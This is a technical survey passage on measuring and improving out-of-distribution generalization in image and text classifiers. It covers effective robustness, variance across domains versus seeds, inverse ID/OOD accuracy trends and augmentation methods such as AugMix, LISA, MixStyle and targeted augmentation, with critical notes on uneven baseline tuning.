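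Effective robustness is sensitive to errors in ID accuracy. If the intervention's true ID accuracy were 86% instead of 85%, the trend would predict an OOD accuracy of 71.9%, and the effective robustness would fall from 1.6 points to 0.1. With 1,000 ID test images, the standard error at 85% accuracy is 1.1 points, so that test set is too small to establish an effect of 1.6 points.

The result also depends on which models define the trend. On iWildCam, networks that start from ImageNet weights follow a different line from networks trained from scratch. A new loss function applied to a pretrained network should be compared with ERM models that start from the same weights, or the measured effect may include the effect of pretraining. If the starting weights are themselves the intervention, as with the CLIP models that lie above the ImageNet trend, the models trained from scratch are the right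 reference.

A useless change can greatly increase effective robustness. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses moves it above the trend line. For example, suppose a ten-class model on the same trend has 95% ID and 87.4% OOD accuracy. If random guesses replace half its answers, its accuracies fall to 52.5% and 48.7%. The trend predicts only 33.1% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of 15.6 points. Effective robustness should therefore always be reported with the ID and OOD accuracies used to calculate it.

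### When the raw gain still matters

Someone choosing between the two models for a new hospital should look at the raw gain. The model trained with the intervention classifies 8.6 more patches correctly out of every 100, and it makes no difference to patients whether that improvement comes from a better model overall or from better handling of the shift.

Effective robustness matters when there are other ways to raise ID accuracy. If a larger network trained with ERM would also reach 85% ID accuracy, the trend predicts 70.4% OOD accuracy for it, and the intervention's advantage over that network is only 1.6 points. If no such network is available, or if it takes more compute to run, the advantage is closer to the full 8.6 points. Miller and colleagues accept that improving ID accuracy is a valid way to improve OOD accuracy, but they want methods that do this to be compared with other ways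 of improving ID accuracy, such as new architectures and training schedules.

The two measures can also disagree about which intervention is better. Suppose another method lowers ID accuracy to 78% and raises OOD accuracy to 66%. Its raw gain is only 2.6 points, but the trend predicts an OOD accuracy of 60.7%, so its effective robustness is 5.3 points. That is higher than the first intervention's, even though this method is less accurate on both test sets. Compared with the baseline, it improves overall accuracy if shifted examples make up more than about 43% of the inputs in deployment, because the 2.6-point gain on those examples then outweighs the 2.0-point loss on the rest.

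### Seeds are not new domains

Repeating a comparison with new random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance in training. It doesn't show how the method would do at another hospital. Let $\sigma_d$ be the standard deviation of the true gain from one domain to another, and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation from one seed to another within a domain. With $D$ independent test domains and $S$ seeds for each, the average gain has a standard error of

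$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{DS}}.$$

More seeds shrink only the second term. If $\sigma_d$ is 3 points and $\sigma_s$ is 2, four domains with three seeds each give a standard error of 1.6 points. Using 100 seeds per domain lowers it only to 1.5, but using 14 domains with three seeds each lowers it to 0.9. DomainBed's standard errors come from repeating the study on the same held-out domains, so they leave out the first term.

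Resampling the test domains takes this variation into account:

1. For each held-out domain, average the gain over seeds. Subtracting the baseline's score on the same domain removes differences in how hard the domains are.
2. Draw $D$ domains at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and average their gains.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

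Zaveri's interval for the new selection rule came from resampling 14 domains in this way. With four domains, resampling can produce only 35 different combinations and the interval tends to be too narrow, so a *t*-interval is safer. It extends 3.18 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, so four domains can establish little. The gains are still not fully independent, because any two models in a leave-one-out test share most of their training domains.

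Camelyon17 has only one official test hospital, so training with ten random seeds can precisely estimate an intervention's effect at that hospital but not how much the effect varies between hospitals. Resampling the hospital's ten test slides would also account for uncertainty about new patients there.

In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) describe leave-one-out testing as a compromise forced by the small number of domains, and they introduce a dataset with many more. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes the standard task definition for covering only one test domain and recommends testing each trained model on several.

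### Averages across datasets

An average over datasets depends on how they are weighted. DomainBed gives each of its seven datasets equal weight, and ERM averaged 67.0% in the July 2020 version. Weighting each of the 31 held-out domains equally would give 67.8%. Weighting each example equally would give about 49%, because DomainNet, where ERM scores 41.2%, supplies three quarters of the images.

One dataset can also decide a ranking. IRM's 11.7-point lead over ERM on Colored MNIST under oracle selection would give it a 1.7-point lead in a seven-dataset average even if the two methods tied on the other six. Methods barely differ on Rotated MNIST, so including it shrinks the differences between their averages. MMD's standard error of 9.5 points on DomainNet is enough by itself to give its average a standard error of 1.4 points.

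Equal weights per dataset are a reasonable default if the tester states them in advance and reports the gain for each dataset alongside the average. To get an interval for the average, the tester can resample domains within each dataset and then apply the same weights. Stanford HAI describes work by researchers who warn that averaging across datasets can hide important variation. A user concerned with one particular shift can learn more from the gain on the most similar dataset than from any average.

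### When better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

Camelyon17 shows no precise trend between ID and OOD accuracy. Models with the same ID accuracy can have OOD accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 95%, and large differences remained even after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs per model. Effective robustness is measured from a trend line, so it is undefined here, and only the raw gain in OOD accuracy can be reported.

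Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a pattern within that spread. They took ten networks that the makers of WILDS had trained with different seeds and retrained only the final layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten epochs (passes through the training data), to produce 1,000 ERM models. Within each of the ten networks, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy in nearly all cases as the number of epochs varied.

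The ERM models covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy, so the researchers also trained final layers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed the layers in each set to rely on different features. As ID accuracy increased among these models, OOD accuracy first rose and then fell. This pattern was not visible when all ten networks were plotted together at a single training length, because the networks differ so much in overall OOD accuracy that the points form a vertical band.

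Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations on four of five further datasets. These included Waterbirds and a set of paper abstracts that a model sorts into 172 subjects, with training and test data from different periods. The results show that a trend on one dataset is no evidence of a trend on another, though they don't contradict the tight trend on ImageNet-V2.

When ID and OOD accuracy are inversely related, choosing the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy will miss the best OOD checkpoint. Finding that checkpoint requires oracle selection. A tester who suspects an inverse relation can plot every checkpoint of each run separately.

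### Label noise

Wrong labels in the training data can turn a positive relation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy into a negative one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by training networks on a version of Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits whose colour agreed with the label less often than in training. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but with more noise, networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

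They repeated the test on satellite images from FMoW, with an added correlation between region and label, and fine-tuned more than 400 networks.

| Training labels | Does the network fit every label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker |

Networks in the last row were smaller, more strongly regularized or stopped early in training. The reversal therefore occurred only when the network memorized the noise. According to further experiments on the same datasets, it also occurred only when the spurious feature was present.

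A network can memorize a wrong label by putting weight on many features that have nothing to do with the task. These weights do little harm while the features vary at random, but a shift that moves many of them in a harmful direction at once can change the prediction. Sanyal and colleagues proved a bound for linear classifiers that use $k$ such features. The probability that the shift flips a positive prediction is at least

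$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

Here the weights on the irrelevant features have sizes between $\tau$ and $M$, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against them. The spread of the shift is $\sigma$, and $C$ is the highest score the classifier gives any example. The bound holds only when $C \le \tau\gamma k$. With $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $C = 10$, the probability is at least 71% for 40 irrelevant features and at least 99.6% for 80.

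More data may not help, because at a fixed noise rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In the researchers' linear simulations, adding data raised ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. The satellite experiment used extreme noise, with a 50% chance of corruption for each label, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. A tester can check for memorization by comparing training accuracy with the estimated share of correct labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong and training accuracy is 100%, the network has memorized the wrong labels.

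### Benchmarks that reward the spurious feature

A tight line may mean that a benchmark can't test for reliance on spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not make such reliance harmful. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal the reliance, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the correlation between the label and the non-causal features either reverses in the test data or becomes much weaker relative to the noise.

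Suppose the core feature is $y$ plus noise with standard deviation 1, in both the training and test data. The spurious feature is $y$ plus independent noise of the same size in the training data, and $b'y$ plus that noise in the test data. The best ID classifier weights the two features equally, so its OOD accuracy is $\Phi((1+b')/\sqrt{2})$, compared with $\Phi(1)$ for a classifier that uses only the core feature.

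| Spurious signal at test time ($b'$) | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no shift) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| −1.0 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

When $b' = 0.7$, the shift lowers the two-feature classifier's accuracy by 3.6 points, but it still beats the classifier that ignores the spurious feature. On a benchmark with this shift, ERM's accuracy would drop, yet any method that removed the spurious feature would score even lower. Ignoring the feature improves accuracy only when $b'$ falls below $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. A drop in ERM's accuracy is therefore not enough to make a dataset suitable for testing this kind of intervention.

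Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. To build better ones, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can break a previously stable correlation. In a medical example from Stanford HAI, a model that detected collapsed lungs relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If the test hospital also X-rays most such patients after treatment, relying on the tube will improve the test score, but the model will miss the untreated patients who need it most.

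"Misspecified" here means only that a dataset is a poor test of whether a method removes spurious features. A dataset on which in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are tightly correlated can still measure how well a model performs on harder photographs or images from new cameras, which may be all a user needs. But a tie between IRM and ERM on such a dataset provides little evidence about whether IRM removes spurious features.

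### Subsets where the trend reverses

Even when models with higher ID accuracy do better on a dataset overall, they can do worse on many of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. For a chosen subset size, they then used an optimizer to search for the examples that minimized the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset.

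The table shows the largest subsets that the researchers count as reversed (a correlation of about −0.3 or lower). The Pearson correlation measures how closely the probit-transformed accuracies follow a line. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Test set | Pearson, all examples | Size of subset | Pearson, subset | Rank, subset | Pearson, random subset of same size |
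|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.80 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 |
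| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 | 0.79 |

A figure caption in the paper gives −0.60 instead of −0.46 for the chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but at these sizes the rank correlation is positive for PACS and for the fifth hospital, so a few extreme models may have caused those two reversals. The result for CivilComments is much stronger.

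Choosing examples by their correlation with ID accuracy could produce a negative correlation from pure noise. If getting an example right had nothing to do with a model's ID accuracy, each example's correlation across the 1,080 models used for selection on the chest X-rays would differ from zero by about $1/\sqrt{1080} \approx 0.03$ by chance, and half the correlations would be negative. Averaging the roughly 35,000 examples with negative correlations would cancel most of the independent noise but keep the small negative correlation they share, so the correlation between their average and ID accuracy would be about −0.98.

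That figure holds only for the models that guided the selection. For new models with independent errors, the expected correlation is zero. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of their models to choose the examples, 20% to choose settings and the last 20% to calculate the reported correlations, so selection noise alone cannot explain the clearly negative values. However, the held-out models share training data, and often an architecture, with the others. In a stricter test, the researchers kept each architecture family entirely on one side of the split. The reversal on the chest X-rays weakened but remained.

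Another control used the examples that models most often got wrong. For small subsets the correlation was usually zero, which the researchers take as evidence that they had not simply found hard or mislabelled examples. This control is weaker than it looks, because there is hardly any variation to correlate when almost every model fails on an example, and because the correlation on the 7,500 hardest X-rays was −0.44. Wrong test labels could also contribute to a reversal, since a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label.

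The researchers held out models but not examples, so their result describes only these particular X-rays. Showing that the pattern generalizes would require a rule for picking similar patients, tested on new patients. As a first step, they compared the subset with the full set. A category of less common pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, while the share of X-rays with no finding barely differed.

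A negative correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy falls. Suppose a subset has 50,000 examples. Every model gets 45,000 of them right, and accuracy on the other 5,000 falls from 60% for the weakest model to 50% for the best. The correlation could be close to −1, but accuracy on the whole subset falls by only one percentage point. For the chest X-rays, overall accuracy rises with ID accuracy even though 77% of the examples are in the reversed subset. Accuracy on that subset must therefore fall, on average, less than about 30% as steeply as it rises on the remaining 23%.

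Salaudeen and colleagues have released the subsets and recommend them as test sets. Because of how they chose the examples, a change that merely lowers ID accuracy can raise the score on these subsets. A study that tests an intervention on them should compare it with an ERM baseline that has the same ID accuracy, such as one stopped earlier in training, and should also report the intervention's accuracy on the full test set.

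## Changing the training data with augmentation

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its examples with the original labels, such as rotated photographs or recoloured slides. It can improve accuracy under distribution shift by making a spurious feature useless during training. If every digit in Colored MNIST gets a random colour, colour no longer predicts the label and the network has to use shape.

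### How augmentation removes a feature

Suppose that, in the earlier two-feature example, augmentation replaces the spurious feature with a random value $x_s'$, which is 2 or −2 with equal probability. If both weights start at zero, the push on the spurious weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{w_c}}\,y\,x_s'\right] = \frac{1}{1+e^{w_c}}\,\mathbb{E}[y\,x_s'] = 0.$$

The spurious weight stays at zero, so accuracy is 100% even if the feature reverses at test time. If augmentation randomizes only a share $p$ of the examples, the first push on that weight is $0.8(1-p)$. The classifier then gets the minority right after one step only if $0.5 > 2 \times 0.8(1-p)$, which requires $p$ above about 69%.

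Full randomization works even when the training data contain no minority examples, because the person who chose the transformation supplied the missing information about which feature to ignore. That person can choose the wrong feature. Ignoring colour works well on ordinary Colored MNIST, but colour is the core feature in Lin and colleagues' second version, where a network that ignored it would score about 10%, compared with 80.1% for ERM.

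### When augmentation helps and when it harms

Suppose the shift consists of applying transformations to images, with transformation $t$ occurring with probability $Q_{\text{test}}(t)$, while augmentation uses it with probability $Q(t)$. Let $R_t$ be the risk on images altered by $t$. If every transformation preserves the label, and $Q_{\text{test}}(t) \leq c\,Q(t)$ for all $t$, then

$$R_{\text{test}} = \sum_t Q_{\text{test}}(t)\,R_t \;\leq\; c\sum_t Q(t)\,R_t = c\,R_{\text{aug}}.$$

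For example, suppose augmentation chooses evenly among ten stains and a new hospital uses one of them. Then $c = 10$, so an average error of 1% on augmented slides means an error of at most 10% at that hospital. If the hospital's stain is not among the ten, no finite $c$ exists, so the bound gives no guarantee.

The bound also fails if a transformation changes the correct label. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) shows how altering the colours of a photograph can make one species of bird look like another, which adds label noise.

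### AugMix step by step

AugMix is meant for corruptions that nobody can specify in advance. It creates an altered copy of a training image $x$ in four steps:

1. Draw three random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that sum to 1.
2. Make three versions of the image, $g_1(x)$, $g_2(x)$ and $g_3(x)$, each by applying one to three random operations in sequence, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours.
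3. Average the three versions pixel by pixel, using the weights.
4. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blend the average with the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,g_i(x).$$

Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognizable. Blending limits this, since the original contributes half of the result on average.

The procedure runs twice per image. The network then predicts class probabilities $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two copies, and training minimizes

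$$\ell(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2} \mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far each prediction lies from the mean prediction $M$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this consistency loss. If a two-class network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three versions of an image, the mean divergence is 0.19. It is zero when all three predictions agree. Only the original image enters the ordinary classification loss, so the copies affect training only through the consistency loss.

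Blending and the consistency loss both contribute to AugMix's improvement. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a Wide ResNet trained with SGD and momentum had an error rate of 26.9%. Random chains of operations lowered it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 14.7%. Blending without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and full AugMix, which uses both, gave 11.2%, 15.7 points below standard training.

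### Gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R

Researchers usually score networks on ImageNet-C by mean corruption error. They divide a network's error on each of 15 corruptions by that of AlexNet, an older network, and average the ratios, so a lower score is better. Training with AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's score from 80.6 to 68.4, and its error on ordinary ImageNet images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues designed AugMix without operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness.

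The methods may not have been tuned equally. The network using AugMix was trained for 180 epochs, while the standard network followed an existing training recipe. The AugMix paper also tried 30 settings for one rival method, which adds noise to patches of the image.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) tested AugMix on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. It also introduced DeepAugment, which passes images through image-processing networks while randomly distorting those networks' weights and internal signals. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50 unless it names another network. ID accuracy is for the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R.

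| Training | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Gain on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 36.1% | – |
| Random speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% | 1.8 points |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 5.0 points |
| Style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 5.4 points |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 6.1 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 10.7 points |
| Standard, larger ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 5.2 points |

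The combination gained 10.7 points with almost no change in ID accuracy, so a better overall model does not explain the gain. But AugMix alone gained no more than a larger network did. The description of the set-up does not mention a hyperparameter search for any of these networks.

The gains did not extend to every shift. Networks trained on photographs of North American shopfronts and tested on French ones had an error rate of 56.7% with standard training, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. French shops differ in architecture, which these augmentations do not imitate. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tests networks on images generated by a diffusion model. AugMix and DeepAugment improved results on ImageNet-C but did about as well as the baseline or worse on the generated images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports only a weak correlation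 between robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

### Mixing pairs of examples

Mixup blends two training examples and their labels:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With random pairs this does not remove a spurious correlation. Mixing multiplies the covariance of the inputs, and their covariance with the labels, by the same factor, $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$. A least-squares linear model depends only on the ratio of the two, so with enough data it gives the spurious feature exactly the same weight as before. In a neural network Mixup can still reduce overfitting, but it roughly tied with ERM in DomainBed.

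*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* introduces LISA, which has two rules for choosing which examples to mix. The first pairs examples with the same label from different domains, such as a waterbird over water and a waterbird over land. If the mixing weight $\lambda$ is as likely to be 0.3 as 0.7, the blended background has the same distribution for both kinds of bird and no longer predicts the label. The second pairs examples with different labels from the same domain, so the label changes while the background stays the same.

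The table shows worst-group accuracy. Upweighting means giving rare groups more weight in training.

| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | Upweighting | Mixup and upweighting | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 56.2% | 88.0% | 85.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 46.4% | 83.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 66.1% | 72.6% |

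On Waterbirds, LISA beats ERM by 25.5 points but beats upweighting by only 1.2. Its pairing rules also increase the share of training examples from rare groups, because a waterbird over water is paired with either a waterbird over land or a landbird over water. Upweighting is therefore the fairer baseline, and LISA's lead over it ranges from 1.2 to 7.3 points.

The gains were smaller on new domains. LISA scored 77.1% on Camelyon17, 6.8 points above ERM, and gained 0.9 to 3.2 points on four other datasets. The Camelyon17 scores for ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO match those of Koh and colleagues exactly, so these baselines were probably not rerun with equal tuning.

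### Borrowing another image's style

In a convolutional network, each channel of an early layer responds to a simple pattern, and the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its values over an image reflect the image's style. MixStyle, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, introduced, blends these statistics with those of another training image, $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$:

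$$x' = \sigma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu_{\text{mix}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\tilde\mu, \qquad \sigma_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\sigma + (1-\lambda)\tilde\sigma.$$

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the first image, and mean 6 and standard deviation 3 in the second. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the new mean is 4 and the new standard deviation is 2, so a value of 3 in the first image becomes 6. It is still one standard deviation above the mean, which preserves the spatial pattern.

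Style transfer with a method called AdaIN uses the same formula with $\lambda = 0$ and then turns the features back into an image. Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, used it to give training images the styles of other training images. They then added it to four domain generalization methods as well as to the baseline, an ERM network trained with SGD and momentum. These are the average accuracies on PACS with a ResNet-18:

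| Method | Flips and crops only | With style transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| Rotation: also predict the image's orientation | 80.6% | 83.8% |
| DG-MMLD: cluster images and align their features | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Epi-FCR: train parts of the network with mismatched partners | 81.5% | 82.2% |
| DDAIG: train a second network to generate new images | 79.7% | 83.6% |

Without style transfer, all four methods beat the baseline by 1.2 to 3.3 points. Adding style transfer improved all four, but it improved the baseline more, leaving them 0.6 to 2.2 points behind. With AlexNet, one method stayed ahead by 0.3 points, which is well within the variation between runs. Much of the four methods' gain over a weakly augmented baseline therefore seems to overlap with the gain from style transfer.

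The methods were not tuned equally, though. The DG-MMLD, Epi-FCR and DDAIG runs kept the settings from their papers, which their creators had chosen without style transfer. Cappio Borlino and colleagues applied style transfer to 90% of images on PACS but 10% on Office-Home, and did not say how they chose these rates. Retuning might restore part of the other methods' lead.

Style transfer helped most when the test images differed in style from the training images. It raised accuracy on sketches from 67.0% to 81.6% but lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.9 points. It improved the baseline by 1.4 points on Office-Home and reduced it by 0.2 on VLCS, whose domains are all photographs.

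### Targeted augmentation

Some features that vary between domains are worth keeping. The background of a wildlife photograph contains spurious features that identify the camera, but it also shows the habitat, which helps predict the species at any camera. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) propose randomizing only the spurious features.

They analysed this in a linear model with unlimited data from each of $D$ training domains. Let $V$ be the extra OOD risk from ignoring all features that vary between domains, relative to the best possible model. If $p$ is the number of such features and $D < p$, then:

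- Without augmentation, the expected extra risk is at least $V(1 - D/p)$.
- Generic augmentation, such as flipping images, has the same lower bound because it does not touch these features.
- Randomizing all of these features gives exactly $V$, however many domains there are.
- Randomizing only the spurious ones gives an extra risk that shrinks roughly like $V\log D/D$ once $D$ is large enough.

In their simulations, 5 of these features were core and 500 were spurious, and the variance between domains was ten times the variance within a domain. With these settings and 200 training domains, the bounds give at least 60% of $V$ without augmentation and at most about 6% with targeted augmentation. Generic augmentation did help in simulations with only 5,000 examples, by keeping the model from memorizing them.

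On iWildCam, the augmentation cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also photographed that species. This changes the trees and rocks but roughly preserves the habitat. On Camelyon17, the augmentation randomly varied the colours of the two stains, hematoxylin and eosin, without altering the shapes of the cells. On BirdCalls, a set of recordings from different microphones, it pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the volume settings.

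| Training | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy | BirdCalls, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2% | 27.8 |
| LISA | 29.6 | 73.6% | 29.4 |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3% | 31.8 |
| Pasting without the habitat restriction | 34.7 | – | 33.7 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5% | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation beat the best generic method by 3.2, 15.2 and 6.0 points, with standard errors of about 0.4, 1.9 and 1.6. The best generic method on the first two datasets was RandAugment, which applies random standard operations such as rotation. Preserving the habitat accounted for 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls. On iWildCam, the targeted network lay above the accuracy-on-the-line trend, whereas generic augmentation only moved networks along it.

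This is one of the fairer comparisons, since each method had ten tuning runs. For iWildCam and Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues chose settings using data from cameras and a hospital that were in neither the training nor the test sets. They used one learning rate for every method on Camelyon17, because the rate affected the balance between ID and OOD accuracy. But targeted augmentation used outside knowledge, including outlines of the animals.

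Augmentation had less room to help when training started from a stronger model. When a large CLIP model was fine-tuned, the same augmentations raised Camelyon17 accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1% with SGD, and iWildCam macro F1 from 43.5 to 45.5 with AdamW. The 25.3-point gain on Camelyon17 therefore applies to a network trained from random weights rather than to networks in general.

### Training on a single domain

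With only one training domain, there is no other hospital or drawing style to borrow from. Adversarial augmentation searches for alterations that the current network finds difficult. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, use the objective

$$\min_\theta \max_\omega\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(\tau_\omega(x)), y) - \lambda\, d_\theta(\tau_\omega(x), x)\right],$$

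plus weight decay. The transformation $\tau_\omega$ alters the image to raise the loss, while the distance $d_\theta$ penalizes moving its features too far from the original's. A small $\lambda$ covers larger shifts but makes it more likely that the altered image no longer matches its label. Their method also lowers the learning rate when small changes to the weights start to grow faster during training.

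They trained a ResNet-18 on one PACS domain at a time and tested it on the other three. Average accuracy was 57.8% for ERM, 58.3% for Mixup, 67.1% for AdvST (an earlier adversarial method) and 69.5% for their method, a gain of 11.7 points over ERM and 2.4 over AdvST. On Office-Home, the gains were 10.8 points over ERM and 1.8 over AdvST. They describe tuning only for their own method, which could explain part of the smaller differences.

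Another option is to train a generator to produce new images. On the same PACS test, one such method, PDEN, scored 65.7%, 7.9 points above ERM but below AdvST. In Cappio Borlino and colleagues' three-domain experiment, the generator in DDAIG added 1.2 points, while simple style transfer added 5.8. Neither experiment used images from a large modern generator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that generated images often lack quality and variety, so networks can overfit to them.

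Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, trained a 3D network with SGD and momentum to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease, using brain scans from 4,647 people in one American cohort. They extended MixStyle with skewness, a measure of how lopsided a channel's values are. They avoided one common source of bias by choosing all settings on the training cohort before testing the network on three outside cohorts with 3,126 people in total.

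| Outside cohort | Baseline, macro F1 | With extended MixStyle | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 48.7 | 51.3 | 2.7 (0.5 to 4.9) |
| AIBL | 55.7 | 60.9 | 5.2 (1.2 to 9.3) |
| OASIS-3 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 3.4 (0.4 to 6.3) |

The gains are averages over ten seeds. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gains on ADNI and AIBL remained statistically significant, but the gain on OASIS-3 did not. The average gain across the three cohorts is 3.8 points. The abstract gives 2.4, which matches an earlier set of three seeds. The intervals come from resampling patients, so they do not show how much the gain would vary between cohorts. A *t*-interval over the three cohorts runs from about 0.5 to 7.1 points.

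In the three-seed comparison, ordinary MixStyle averaged 2.8 points below the baseline. Batool and colleagues suggest that random changes to feature statistics can distort signs of disease. Adding a fourth statistic, kurtosis, to their own method removed most of its gain. They say they tuned every method on the training cohort, but also that they left five of the other methods at their default settings. The comparison with the baseline is therefore stronger evidence than the ranking against those five.

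## Penalizing differences between training domains

Augmentation works when someone knows which features to randomize. When nobody does, the domain labels may help, because a spurious feature often behaves differently from one training domain to the next. The methods in this family favour whatever holds across the training domains, on the assumption that it will also hold in a new one. Most of them minimize

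$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m} R_d(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta),$$

where $R_d$ is the average loss in training domain $d$, $m$ is the number of training domains, $\Omega$ measures a difference between domains and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM with equal weight on each domain.

### Matching feature distributions

CORAL compares the values in the network's last hidden layer. If $\mu_d$ and $C_d$ are their mean and covariance in domain $d$, the penalty is

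$$\Omega = \sum_{d<d'} \left(\|\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\|^2 + \|C_d-C_{d'}\|^2\right).$$

If a network's features have the same statistics at two hospitals, a final classifier that works at one should also work at the other. CORAL comes from domain adaptation, where it matches the statistics of the training data to those of unlabelled test data. In domain generalization, it can only match the training domains to each other.

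DANN trains a second classifier $g$ to tell from the features $\Phi(x)$ which domain an example comes from, while the network learns features that make this impossible:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\,\max_g\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d} R_d(w\circ\Phi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g(\Phi(x)), d)\right].$$

Here $w$ is the final classifier. A gradient reversal layer implements this by passing the features to $g$ unchanged and flipping the sign of the gradient during backpropagation.

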